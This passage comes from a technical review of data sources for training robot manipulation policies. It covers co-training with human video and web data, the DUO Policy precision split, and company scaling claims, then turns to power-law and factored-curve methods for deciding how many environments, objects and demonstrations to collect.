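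Video of people at work is more plentiful still and shows more varied places, but it has no robot actions. Getting them requires estimating the hand's position in each image and converting it to a gripper position, and both steps add error. The video also lacks force measurements and the close-up view from a camera on the robot's wrist.

A simulator tracks the position of every object and can repeat a task thousands of times without damaging anything. But *RoboDojo* points out that simulators can't fully reproduce contact between objects, errors in the robot's movements or noise in its sensors. The DiscoDemo experiment showed that simulated data can still be useful on real robots.

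Web images and text contain no robot movement, but they can teach a policy names, categories and spatial relations, so that it connects "the glass behind the bowl" with the right part of the image.

Only the robot's own rollouts record the states that its particular policy reaches. But a failed rollout doesn't show what the robot should have done, so a person has to take over and correct it, or training has to reward success.

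### The Toyota co-training study

Most studies add one kind of data to one robot's training data, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, by Lin, Arora and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, tested five kinds with the same model and target robot. Co-training means training on data from the target robot together with other kinds of data. The team trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated rollouts and 2,835 real ones.

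The target robot's data covered 403 tasks over 523 hours. The team added the other data in three ways: mixed in from the start, only in a first phase before training on the target robot, or in both phases. The table shows how the added data affected performance on changed scenes, new tasks and following instructions. Human video appears twice because the team used it in two forms.

| Added data | Effect | Best time to use it |
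|---|---|---|
| Images and text about objects and spatial relations | Helped | Both phases |
| Written descriptions of the robot's own recordings | Helped | First phase only |
| Recordings from other robots (1,150 hours, 12 set-ups) | Helped | First phase only |
| Written descriptions of human video (2,271 hours) | Helped | Both phases |
| Movement codes inferred from video | Helped only with little target-robot data | First phase only |
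| The robot's actions rewritten as discrete symbols | No significant gain, and one version did worse on new tasks | None |

None of the added data significantly changed success on tasks and conditions that the robot's own data already covered. The evaluation ran 50 rollouts of each of 13 such tasks, so it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but there was no large difference. If a robot drops plates even though its own data covers similar plates and kitchens, adding web images will probably not fix the problem.

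The study is good evidence that co-training helps with unfamiliar views and instructions, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar movements. The "changed scenes" differed in lighting, background, textures and camera settings, which are visual changes under ★-Gen's definition. The new tasks used familiar objects in familiar surroundings, and some required the robot to recombine steps it had learned.

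A policy that first learned movement codes from video did better on new tasks, but it had also trained for longer, so this result alone could not show that the video helped. The team then trained two policies on all the robot data, one of them after a first phase on video, and the video phase made no difference. The codes did help when the target robot had little data of its own, and the benefit shrank as that data grew.

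The benefits of the useful sources added up. With all of them, the policy succeeded in 72.6% of simulated rollouts on new tasks and completed an average of 69.4% of the work in real-world tests of following instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 200 demonstrations of each of three long tasks, including putting away clean dishes, which required inserting a wine glass into a rack. The policy completed 90.2% of the steps on average and outperformed both a policy pretrained only on the target robot's data and one without pretraining. Those two often failed by small margins, such as when grasping a transparent cup. Broad data can make precise skills easier to learn from a few demonstrations, although this comparison doesn't separate the contribution of each source.

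### Human video as a source of movement

Lin and colleagues used human video as descriptions or inferred codes. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, instead used the path of the hand itself as an action for the robot to imitate. Their 28 hours of training data came from 532 videos of people cooking with natural movements, not staged to resemble a robot's. A head camera and several fixed cameras recorded each video, so the team could triangulate the right hand in three dimensions.

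They added these videos to robot demonstrations of six tasks, including stacking, pouring and handling a book. Each training environment had its own object and background, with 50 robot demonstrations in each. They then tested the robot in four new environments per task.

| Training environments per task | Robot data only | With human video | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0% | 41.7% | 29.7 |
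| 5 | 32.5% | 53.6% | 21.1 |
| 10 | 53.6% | 66.1% | 12.5 |

Training on five environments with video worked as well as training on ten without it. Across the six tasks, the same 28 hours of video replaced 1,500 robot demonstrations. The exact match is partly luck, since the margins of error are about ±13 points, but video clearly helps less as robot data increases.

Li and colleagues examined failures in environments where video had helped, to find out whether the policies had learned movement from it or only what things look like. On five of the six tasks, the policies trained without video always got near the object, and when they failed, they missed it by a few centimetres. Adding video raised success on those tasks from 29% to 83%, which suggests that it improved the movement. Choosing environments where video had helped inflates this gain, but it doesn't explain why the misses became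 rarer. On pouring, the most complex task, the policy trained without video seldom reached the object, so the team couldn't tell whether video had taught movement or only appearance.

The result depended heavily on the quality of the hand positions. With positions from a program that used only the head camera's view, success at three environments was 24.7%, still about twice the robot-only figure. The program's hand joints were 19 cm from their triangulated positions on average, although the shape of the hand was accurate to within 2 cm. When the team added artificial noise to the good positions on two tasks, success fell from 48% to 30% and then to 20%. Ordinary web video has only one view, so the 41.7% is closer to an upper limit than to what a team could get from it today.

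Scene variety may matter more than hours here too. The 28 hours of natural cooking video produced better policies on all six tasks than 145 hours of laboratory video, with average success of about 42% versus 19%. The researchers attribute the difference to scene variety but did not isolate its effect, since the two collections also differ in their movements and tasks.

Differences between cameras can cancel the benefit of human video. The same cup looks larger or smaller depending on the lens, so Li and colleagues had to match the scale of the human and robot images. In one task, a badly mismatched scale left success at 25%, no better than with robot data alone. The model also needed separate layers for human and robot actions. Average success dropped from about 42% to 17.5% when both used the same layers, as in π0. Poor results with human video may therefore be due to the training method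 as much as the data.

### Where human data stops being precise enough

The useful range of human data can be stated as an inequality. Jia, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DUO Policy*, write $\varepsilon(s)$ for the largest error from which the task can still succeed in state $s$, and $\eta(s)$ for the error that comes from converting a human hand movement into a gripper movement. Human data is good enough where

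$$|\eta(s)| < \varepsilon(s)$$

and misleads the policy where the error exceeds the tolerance. Suppose the conversion is off by 2 cm (an illustrative figure). If the table-clearing robot can grasp a mug from anywhere within 3 cm of the ideal position, human data will do for the mug. If a plate has to enter a rack slot with 5 mm to spare, the same data teaches the robot to hit the wire.

Jia and colleagues therefore split the work between two policies. One learns from human hand movements and brings the gripper to the right place, using cameras that see the whole scene. The other learns from robot data and makes the final adjustments, using cameras on the robot's wrist. A third component decides which one is in control. To collect the robot data, an operator lets the first policy run and takes over when it is about to fail, so most of the operator's effort goes into the precise steps.

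The study's best-known result, an insertion learned from 40 robot demonstrations, comes from simulation. The task was to put a pod into a coffee machine that could stand anywhere in a large area of the table. The team replaced human data with 300 demonstrations by a different robot arm, with position errors of up to 2 cm. With 40 corrected episodes from the target arm, DUO succeeded in 71% of tests, compared with 56% for the best alternative. In a separate run, where a person made the corrections, success was 85.7% with the imprecise demonstrations and 18.3% without them, because the 40 episodes were enough to learn the insertion but not to learn to reach the machine wherever it stood.

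In another test, the robot data consisted of 18 episodes from one part of the table, and DUO succeeded in 78% of trials there and 79% elsewhere. The pod holder looks the same to the wrist camera wherever the machine stands, and the second policy outputs movements relative to the gripper, so a correction learned in one place works in another. The robot data therefore did not have to cover different positions, which explains why so few episodes were enough.

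Real hand data appeared in three tasks on a real arm. All methods had the same time for collecting data.

| Task | DUO | Robot data only | One policy trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a laptop and book, placing a mouse | 17/20 | 9/20 | 0/20 |
| Sorting bags of candy | 72/80 | 28/80 | 47/80 |
| Making coffee from a pod | 14/20 | 2/20 | 2/20 |

On the candy task, DUO reached 90% success after people spent 10 minutes recording 216 hand movements and 30 minutes correcting the robot. The policy trained on robot data alone needed 110 minutes of collection to reach 82.5%. Adding human data to a single policy can do harm, as the last column shows. Compared with robot data alone, it raised success on the candy task but reduced successes on the first task from 9 to none.

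These results may not carry over to web video, because people made the hand recordings in the robot's own workspace, in front of calibrated depth cameras, while a program warned them about movements the robot couldn't follow. The corrections are also specific to one version of the first policy, so a new version might need new ones. On an easy stacking task in simulation, single policies trained on all the data reached up to 98% and did slightly better than DUO, so the split helps only where precision matters.

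### Whether to mix the sources or train on them in turn

Heng and colleagues also tested human data on a humanoid robot that had to put a bread roll in a basket. They recorded 50 robot episodes with the roll in a fixed position, then 700 episodes of people doing the task with other positions, objects and backgrounds. They trained first on the human episodes and then on the robot episodes. Each figure is out of 30 trials.

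| Test | Robot data only | Human data, then robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the robot data | 29 | 30 |
| New position | 12 | 21 |
| New object | 10 | 20 |
| New background | 9 | 25 |

"New" here means absent from the robot data. The human recordings contained the same test objects and backgrounds, so the experiment shows that human data can fill a known gap in the robot data, but not how the robot would handle a tablecloth that appears in neither set. The smaller gains for position and object, which change the movement, fit the inequality above, but with 30 trials each, the differences between the gains are uncertain.

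Training on human and robot data together produced no successes in HumDex. Heng and colleagues suspect that similar images called for conflicting actions from the human and the robot body. Li and colleagues, however, drew half of every training batch from human data, and their model improved. It had separate layers for the two bodies, and HumDex's model apparently did not. That would explain the different results, although the robots, tasks and amounts of data also differed. A team whose model lacks separate layers should probably train on human data first and robot data last.

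### The right intention without reliable execution

Web data poses a different problem from human video, because it can help a robot choose the right object but still leave it unable to pick the object up. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured these abilities separately. Its test suite, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, reworded instructions and distracting items. The suite counts the robot's intention as correct if the gripper comes close to the right object at any moment.

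| Policy | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 without earlier robot training | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| π0 with earlier robot training | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

The first four start from models pretrained on images and text, while Octo does not, which suggests that web pretraining supplies much of the intention. But Octo is also far smaller, and no test in the suite separates the effect of size from that of pretraining.

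The gap between intention and execution, which Fang and colleagues describe as a failure under unfamiliar conditions, also occurs in familiar ones. On the original tasks, π0 with earlier robot training approached the right object in 99% of attempts and completed 48%. Familiarity is also a poor predictor of grasping success. The policies generally grasped a Coke can, which was absent from their fine-tuning data, more often than a carrot, which was common in it. An object's shape seems to have mattered more than its familiarity.

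Fine-tuning on reworded instructions helped π0 identify the right object. It then approached that object 98.6% of the time whether or not the verb was unusual, but an unusual verb still reduced completed tasks from 57% to 45%. Models had trouble choosing the right object when a word in the instruction also matched another object. For example, when an orange was nearby and the instruction was to put the orange juice on a plate, all the models often disturbed the wrong object.

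The version of π0 without robot pretraining did better throughout, which is surprising because Allshire and colleagues found that more robot pretraining helped on every task they tried. Their pretraining data came largely from stations like the one they used for testing. The π0 checkpoint had been trained on data from other robots, and Fang and colleagues tested it on one simulated arm. Robot pretraining may help less, or even hurt performance, when the test robot differs from those in the pretraining data, but Toyota's gains from other robots' data are evidence against this.

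For the table-clearing robot, web data is a sensible way to teach the meaning of "leave the glasses" and the many names for a bowl, but the robot has to learn how to grip objects from other data.

### What companies report at large scale

The academic studies use tens to thousands of hours of human data. Two companies say their robots keep improving with far larger amounts, though both are reporting on their own products.

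The technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA that Xiaomi pretrained on over 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data. An image-and-text model labelled the whole collection in about two weeks by describing how the scene changed in each short clip. Post-training used about 10,000 hours, of which over 7,200 came from Xiaomi's own robots in homes. Those robot recordings made up 85% of what the model trained on in that stage, so the handheld data gave the robots a better starting point but did not replace robot data.

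Xiaomi trained models on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of its 100,000-hour collection. Each increase in data reduced the error in predicted actions on held-out handheld recordings. With the two smallest amounts, the error began to rise again during training, a sign that the model was memorising. Making the model larger helped less than adding data. The tests stopped at 20,000 hours, so they don't show what the remaining 80,000 contributed. They also measured prediction error, which Allshire and colleagues found to be an unreliable guide to success on a real robot.

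The project page for Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that success in unfamiliar homes rose steadily with the amount of pretraining data and showed no sign of levelling off. On four new tasks, with under ten hours of demonstrations per task on average, success was 75% for Xiaomi's model and 40% for π0.5. With under 40 hours, it was 85% and 53%. All the scores for single tasks are multiples of ten, which suggests few trials, and Xiaomi's model fell from 70% to 60% on refilling a printer when it had more data. The two models also differ in design, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the handheld data alone.

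On the simulated tasks of *RoboDojo*, an outside benchmark whose leaderboard is maintained by a non-profit foundation, Xiaomi Robotics reports a success rate of 13.9%, compared with 8.8% for the next best model. The relative gain is large, but the policy still fails in about six out of seven attempts.

Dyna Robotics (2026) says in a press release that it pretrained its model DYNA-2 on over a million hours of video from people's head cameras and no robot data. The model learns to predict both the next images and the next actions. The company reports that performance on 15 tasks rose with the amount of human video. It also reports that more pretraining, with the same post-training data, raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%.

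If that figure is reliable, it is the strongest evidence that human video can improve precise work, and it far exceeds what the findings of Jia and colleagues suggest. But the press release omits the number of trials and the tolerances of the tasks. Its other headline result, a pass rate of 87% at a customer's site compared with 46% for the earlier DYNA-1, is weak evidence of the value of video. Dyna Robotics says it compared the two models using matched datasets, in which case the gain would come from the new design.

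The claims conflict less with the Toyota results than they first appear to. Toyota found that movements inferred from video helped when robot data was scarce, and both companies emphasise learning new tasks from a few hours of robot data. EgoScale, the training scheme for robot hands, takes the same approach. A company with thousands of hours of robot data on its target task might benefit less.

### Can recordings ever cover enough?

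These comparisons reflect a disagreement about whether any amount of recorded behaviour can prepare a robot for ordinary homes. Some researchers expect larger and more varied datasets to be enough, while others expect robots to learn much of what they need by practice, mostly through reinforcement learning in simulation.

Practice automatically produces the states that a policy reaches through its own errors, which data recorded in advance can't target. In simulation, a thousand copies of the robot can drop a glass at once without doing any damage. The robot is also rewarded for the result, so it can discover a grip that suits its own hand and that no person would use. This approach already works for balance, where nobody could demonstrate the motor forces that keep a humanoid standing. The humanoid in HumDex stays upright with a ready-made controller of a kind that developers usually train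 in simulation, and the human recordings only supply its target positions.

Rare events are a weaker reason to use simulation when people can stage them by hand. Suppose a plate wedges sideways in the rack once in 10,000 dishes. At a dish a minute, ordinary recording would take over 16,000 hours to collect 100 examples. A simulator can start every attempt with a wedged plate, but a person could also wedge 100 plates and record the remedy in an afternoon. Simulation has the advantage for failures that nobody thought to stage.

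Supporters of recorded data can answer that a policy doesn't need an example of every case, only enough examples to learn which differences matter. In the coffee pod example, 18 corrected episodes from one part of a table worked across the rest of it. Simulation also has a coverage problem, because someone has to build the kitchens, choose the dishes, set the friction and define success, and the robot practises only on what they included. If simulated plates slide more easily than real wet ones, the robot will learn the wrong force even after a million attempts. Li and colleagues name reward design, the search for successful behaviour and transfer to real robots as reasons reinforcement learning is hard to scale.

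Much of the disagreement is about how well simulators reproduce contact. Where they do it well, practice in simulation can supply corrections with less human effort, and DiscoDemo's results with pegs and cubes suggest that this is feasible for rigid objects. For wet crockery or cloth, real-world recordings look safer for now. The two approaches also depend on each other. A robot that never succeeds earns no reward to learn from, and Li and colleagues suggest using human video to make a policy good enough to start practising. Correcting a real robot while it works, as in DUO, is a middle course. The physics is right and the errors are the policy's own, but each correction takes an operator's time.

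In a direct test, two teams would start with the same policy and the same budget. One would spend it on recordings and the other on simulated practice, and both robots would then be tested in the same unfamiliar kitchens. Until someone runs this test, a team building the table-clearing robot would do well to get variety from human and web data and reserve most of its robot time for the rack.

### Evidence for each source and capability

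In the table below, "strong" means controlled comparisons on several tasks, including tests on a real robot, support the source. "Some" means the support comes from a few tasks, from simulation, or from a comparison that changed more than the data. "Claim" means the support comes from a company's own figures. "Weak" means the source did not produce reliable results by itself, and a dash means none of the studies above tested it separately.

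| Source | New surroundings and objects | New tasks and instructions | Reaching new positions | Precise contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target robot, remote-controlled | Strong | Some | Some | Some |
| Other robots | Strong | Strong | – | – |
| Handheld grippers | Claim | Claim | – | Claim |
| Human video or hand recordings | Strong | Strong, as written descriptions | Some | Weak, with one company claim to the contrary |
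| Simulation | – | – | Some | Some |
| Web images and text | Strong | Strong | – | Weak |
| The robot's own rollouts, with corrections | – | – | Some | Some |

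## Estimating how many environments, objects and demonstrations are needed

After choosing which sources and combinations to record, developers must decide how much data to collect. Ten kitchens may be too few for a robot that has to work in any home, while recording in a thousand could cost more than the robot's lifetime revenue. Two methods use a smaller first batch of data to guide this decision. A power law predicts how fast errors fall as the number of places and objects grows. Factored scaling curves predict which factor to vary in the next demonstrations to improve performance most.

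### A power law for places and objects

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fitted such a law in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, which Cowling cites as Lin and colleagues. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on a real robot. They worked mostly on two tasks. In one, the robot pours from a bottle into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on its pad.

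For each task, the team collected three datasets, with about 120 demonstrations per object or environment. The first had 32 objects in one environment, the second had one object in 32 environments, and the third had 32 environments with a different object in each. "Object" means everything the task involves, so a bottle and its mug count as one. The team trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects, environments or object-environment pairs, using all or some of the demonstrations. They tested each policy in 40 trials with objects, environments or both that were absent from its training data. The trials were blind and mixed the policies in random order, and testers gave up to three points per step.

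The error that remained fell roughly as a power of the number of objects or environments:

$$1 - S = \beta X^{-\alpha}$$

Here $S$ is the score on a scale from 0 to 1, and $X$ is the number of objects, environments or environment–object pairs in the training data. Multiplying $X$ by $k$ multiplies the error by $k^{-\alpha}$, so halving the error requires multiplying $X$ by $2^{1/\alpha}$. The last column below follows from that formula.

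| Task | What varied | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Increase that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | Objects | 0.703 | 0.825 | 2.7 times |
| Pouring | Environments | 0.844 | 1.180 | 2.3 times |
| Pouring | Both | 0.579 | 1.068 | 3.3 times |
| Mouse | Objects | 0.697 | 0.826 | 2.7 times |
| Mouse | Environments | 0.466 | 0.827 | 4.4 times |
| Mouse | Both | 0.683 | 1.263 | 2.8 times |

If the exponent is 0.683, a team with 32 pairs would need about 88 in total to halve its error and over 900 to cut it to a tenth. The exponents for environments differ so much between the two tasks that neither would be a safe guess for a third task, such as loading a dishwasher.

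### 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each

Adding demonstrations in the same environments helped much less than adding environments. The table shows scores in new environments with new objects. The first three rows use about 900 demonstrations in total, and the last uses about 3,600.

| Pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 110 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | about 56 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
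| 32 | about 28 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 32 | about 110 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over four times as many pairs raised the scores by 0.22 and 0.31, while recording four times as many demonstrations of the same 32 pairs raised them by 0.03 and 0.05. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend 32 environments, each with its own object and 50 demonstrations. They tried this on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, for which four people collected the data in one afternoon. In eight new places, the success rate was 87.5% for the towel and 90% for the charger, compared with 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse in the earlier tasks. Results varied between places. Pouring succeeded in every trial in four of the eight, but in only two of five trials in another.

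After 50 demonstrations of the same pair, more add little. When the total number of demonstrations is fixed, however, collecting fewer from each of more pairs can work better. In the table, 28 demonstrations from each of 32 pairs did better than 56 from each of 16. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) extended this comparison in simulation, using a cup-stacking task. It kept the total at 1,000 demonstrations and raised the number of simulated worlds from 10 to 1,000, at which point each world had one demonstration on average. Success on 100 unseen scenes rose throughout. When the set of worlds was fixed, more demonstrations helped at first and then made little difference.

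A simulator can generate a new environment with little effort, but a team with a real robot has to move it to each new place. Suppose, for illustration, that setting up the table-clearing robot in a kitchen takes four hours and recording one demonstration takes two minutes. Collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 kitchens then takes about 181 hours, including 128 hours of setup. Doubling the number of demonstrations in those kitchens would take another 53 hours. In the same time, the team could add nine kitchens with 50 demonstrations each, which would cut the error by about 16% if error falls as a power law in the number of kitchens with an exponent of 0.683.

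Recording several objects in each environment can make up for a shortage of environments. With two environments, policies trained on four objects in each scored about twice as high as policies trained on one object in each, although the four-object policies also had more demonstrations. With 16 environments, the extra objects made no clear difference.

Recording one object per place creates the diagonal pattern from the section on misleading correlations, where the surroundings identify the object. This did little harm here because each policy had only one task, so it couldn't use the room to infer which task to do. A robot that follows instructions still needs demonstrations of several tasks in each kitchen.

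### How far the curve can be trusted

For the mouse task, Hu and colleagues used the curve to predict that a score of 0.99 in new places with new objects would take 1,191 environment-object pairs, 37 times as many as they had. They left testing this prediction to future work.

Each curve is also fitted to six points, so a single point can change the estimate substantially. Refitting the line to the published scores without the score at one pair lowers the estimate from 1,191 to about 500, while leaving out only the score at 32 pairs raises it to about 9,800. A buyer who planned on 1,191 could therefore need about eight times as many, or about half as many.

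The six points don't form a straight line either. With a single exponent of 0.683, every doubling of the number of pairs would cut the error by 38%. The measured error hardly changed between one pair and two (0.88 to 0.85), but fell by more than 60% between 16 and 32 (0.21 to 0.08). With more pairs, the error may go on falling faster than the curve predicts, or it may level off above zero. Hu and colleagues accept that some error might remain however much data a team collects, but they judged six points too few to estimate how much. If 2% remained, the score could never reach 0.99.

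*RoboJEPA* (2026) provides separate evidence that exponents change. It increased the computing power used to train world models, which predict what a robot's cameras will show next. A curve whose exponent changes as computing power increases predicted held-out results with errors two to three times smaller than those of a plain power law. The mouse experiment used different models and varied a different quantity, so this result is a reason for caution but can't be used to correct that experiment's estimates.

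The amount of data needed also depends on the model. Hu and colleagues trained the pouring policy on demonstrations from the same 32 pairs with different versions of the image encoder, the part of the network that processes the camera images. The policy scored 0.90 with a large pretrained encoder that was fully fine-tuned, 0.66 with a small pretrained encoder, and 0.03 with a large encoder trained from scratch. A team that changes its model should expect to estimate the curve again.

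Each of these policies did one short task, but the table-clearing robot must do at least five. If it succeeded at each of five tasks 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the whole job $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the time. Completing the job 95% of the time would take about 99% success on each task, so the failure rate per task would have to fall from 10% to about 1%. If failures followed the mouse curve, that would require 29 times as many pairs.

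### What later studies confirmed and changed

*π0.5* (2025), which introduced the VLA of that name, tested how training on more environments affects performance on longer tasks. It compared versions of the model trained on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of unique training samples for each version. The test tasks were putting dishes in a sink, packing items into a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed, all in mock homes absent from the training data. Average performance generally improved as the number of locations grew, and continued to improve well past 32 locations.

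With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Matching that second model is a more useful target than a fixed score, because it shows when unfamiliar surroundings are no longer the main problem. But both models did much worse without pretraining on data from other robots and the web, so the number of homes a team needs depends on what else is in its training data.

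With training data from more environments, the robot also got better at picking out the objects people named. It improved faster on new examples of familiar kinds of object than on kinds absent from its data. Data from more kitchens will include more household items by chance, but a team that needs the robot to recognise a particular item, such as a salad spinner, should include it deliberately.

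*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (November 2026) separated the two kinds of variety more strictly. It trained an existing policy further with two methods, using 1 to 16 scenes that all contained the same object. Success in unseen scenes rose by 36.5 percentage points with one method and 31 with the other. With unseen objects, both methods made the policy worse than before, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew. When the researchers varied the object instead, the better method made the policy worse with one or four objects and better with eight. For the table-clearing robot, this suggests counting kitchens and dishes separately and setting a minimum for each.

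In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,600 demonstrations of each of four tasks, with 16 kinds of object in four places, and drew a box around the target object in the policy's camera image. Performance rose with the number of kinds of object but levelled off towards an upper limit, whereas a pure power law would continue towards a perfect score. The scoring method may partly explain this limit, because a slow success scored lower than a quick one. Like Hu and colleagues, they advise adding kinds of object before adding demonstrations of each.

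Training in more scenes may not always be better when the amount of computing is fixed. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) trained robots by trial and error in up to 100 generated scenes under this constraint. Its researchers suspect that beyond 25 to 50 scenes, the benefit of adding another is increasingly offset by less practice in each. This hypothesis concerns trial-and-error training, and *Real2Worlds2Real* found no such limit with demonstrations.

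*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the evidence supports consistent gains from diversity but does not establish universal exponents. It calls for experiments that vary the amount and the diversity of data independently, with the training procedure held fixed. At present, an exponent measured on someone else's task can justify running a pilot but cannot replace it.

### When more demonstrations stop helping

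The threshold of 50 demonstrations per pair came from tasks that tolerate errors of a centimetre or so, and Hu and colleagues expect that more dexterous tasks may need more. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used simulation to measure how many more. A robot arm had to put a square peg in a hole. They varied the clearance from 4 to 10 mm and, for each clearance, trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations $N$.

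The failure rate again fell as a power of $N$, but the exponent depended on the clearance. At 10 mm it was 0.72, so halving the failure rate took 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 4 mm it was 0.19, so halving the failure rate took 38 times as many. These results are consistent with the plateau in the mouse and pouring tasks, because each peg demonstration used a new arrangement of peg and hole, drawn from the same range as the test, and additional demonstrations therefore also added coverage.

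Xu and colleagues then fitted a second curve for the number of demonstrations that a given success rate requires at clearance $P$:

$$\log_2 N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

(The paper writes plain "log", and its figures are consistent with base 2.) As $P$ approaches the limit $c$, which was 2.35 mm, the required number of demonstrations grows without bound. For 50% success, the fitted curve gives about 430 demonstrations at 10 mm, 1,900 at 5 mm and 7,300 at 4 mm.

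That limit depended on the equipment and the style of demonstration. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 mm. The original demonstrations came from a program that made two extra corrections at the mouth of the hole. Replacing it with a program that inserted the peg in one go lowered the limit to 1.27 mm, even though the new program succeeded only about half the time at 5 mm and the team had to discard its failures. The researchers think the extra corrections made the next action ambiguous for the policy.

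These results come from simulation, with one training run per point, so the exact limits won't transfer to a dish rack. The approach can still save money. If the table-clearing robot places plates reliably in wide slots but fails in narrow ones, the team can test a few widths in between. A steady decline as the slots narrow suggests a limit in the cameras or the demonstrations, and the team should check those before paying for another thousand recordings.

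Extra data can also fail to help because of what the policy has learned to rely on. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* increased SmolVLA's training data from 10,000 to 100,000 trajectories with objects in fully random positions, but the robot got no better at any part of the task, and the model still had difficulty connecting words with objects.

The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives about 5 hours of fine-tuning data for simple tasks and more than 100 hours for complex two-armed ones. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and they don't cover how many homes or objects the data should include.

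### Factored scaling curves

A power law for environments treats a kitchen as one unit, with its lighting, table, clutter and camera angle all changing together. It can't reveal that a robot copes well with new lighting and badly with new table heights. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate the value of more data for each factor. The procedure has six steps:

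1. Record a starting dataset in which each demonstration varies one factor, as in the L pattern, with the same number for every factor.
2. Take out all the demonstrations that vary one factor, and train a policy on the rest.
3. Add them back in steps, and train a new policy at each step.
4. Test every policy in the target conditions, with factor values that are absent from the training data.
5. Fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size the dataset would have after more collection.
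6. Repeat this for the other factors and spend the budget where the predicted gain is largest.

Suppose the starting dataset has $n_i$ demonstrations that vary factor $i$ and $r_i$ others. The curve for that factor is

$$F_i(n) = 1 - \frac{a}{(r_i + n)^{b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers found by the fit and $n$ is the number of demonstrations of the factor that are back in the data, so the bracket contains the total size of the training set. The predicted gain per demonstration from a budget of $K$ more is

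$$P_i = \frac{F_i(n_i + K) - F_i(n_i)}{K}$$

The curve measures overall success in the target conditions, so it includes any effect that varied lighting has on other skills, such as handling clutter. About four values of $n$ are often enough to fit the curve. The team usually drew one curve for two factors together, which requires fewer policies and gives each curve a wider range of data.

Suppose a table-clearing robot is trained on 240 demonstrations, 30 for each of eight factors, and succeeds 50% of the time in test kitchens. Without the 60 demonstrations that vary object position and table height, success falls to 37%. A curve through those two results predicts that 100 more demonstrations varying these two factors would raise success to 62%, a gain of 12 points. Without the 60 that vary lighting and table surface, success falls only to about 46%, and the predicted gain from 100 more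 is 4 points.

Under the proportional rule, each pair's share of the demonstrations equals its share of the predicted gains. If these are the only two pairs, the first gets 12 / (12 + 4) = 75% of the 100 demonstrations and the second gets 25%. The team would divide the first pair's 75 demonstrations about evenly between object position and table height. Another rule gives all the demonstrations to the pair with the largest predicted gain, which here is object position and table height.

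### Results of the two budget rules

Zha and colleagues compared their method with three others on five simulated tasks. One alternative collected the same number of demonstrations for every factor, another collected them only for the factor with the lowest success rate, and the third used Re-Mix, a method for weighting datasets. The figures are average success rates in percent. The row for the proportional rule is an average of the task results in the paper.

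| How the budget was spent | 20 more demonstrations | 100 more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Factored curves, all on the best pair | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Factored curves, in proportion to gains | 52.2 | 58.2 |
| Weakest factor first | 50.8 | 58.5 |
| Equal for every factor | 48.1 | 55.4 |
| Re-Mix weights | 45.0 | 47.2 |

The headline figure of 66.9% comes from collecting all the new demonstrations for the best pair. With 100 more demonstrations, the proportional rule did no better on average than starting with the weakest factor, a much simpler rule that needs no curves. Results also differed widely between tasks. On one version of pulling a cube with a tool, collecting everything for the best pair gave 83.5% and the proportional rule gave 49.8%. The proportional rule did better on picking up a toy tomato and placing it on a plate, where all the factors mattered about equally. Zha and colleagues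 suggest concentrating the new demonstrations on one pair if it stands out and spreading them across pairs if the curves look alike.

Putting all the new demonstrations into the best pair worked less well when the starting dataset was larger. When the team started a peg insertion task with 480 demonstrations, twice the usual number, and added 100, success was 72.4% with the proportional rule, 62.3% with everything on the best pair and 56.0% with equal collection. With 500 more demonstrations, the order changed again: equal collection reached 63.0%, the proportional rule 59.4% and the best pair 56.5%. The best pair had probably reached the flat part of its curve, so demonstrations covering the other factors helped more.

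Adding data also lowered success in several of these runs, which the team attributes to saturation and noisy evaluation. Rollout noise can't explain much of the drop, because each simulated policy had 3,000 to 4,800 rollouts. Differences between training runs are a likelier cause, and so is the fixed amount of training, since every policy had 50,000 updates regardless of how much data it had. In either case, a difference of a few points between two policies is weak evidence about which data was better.

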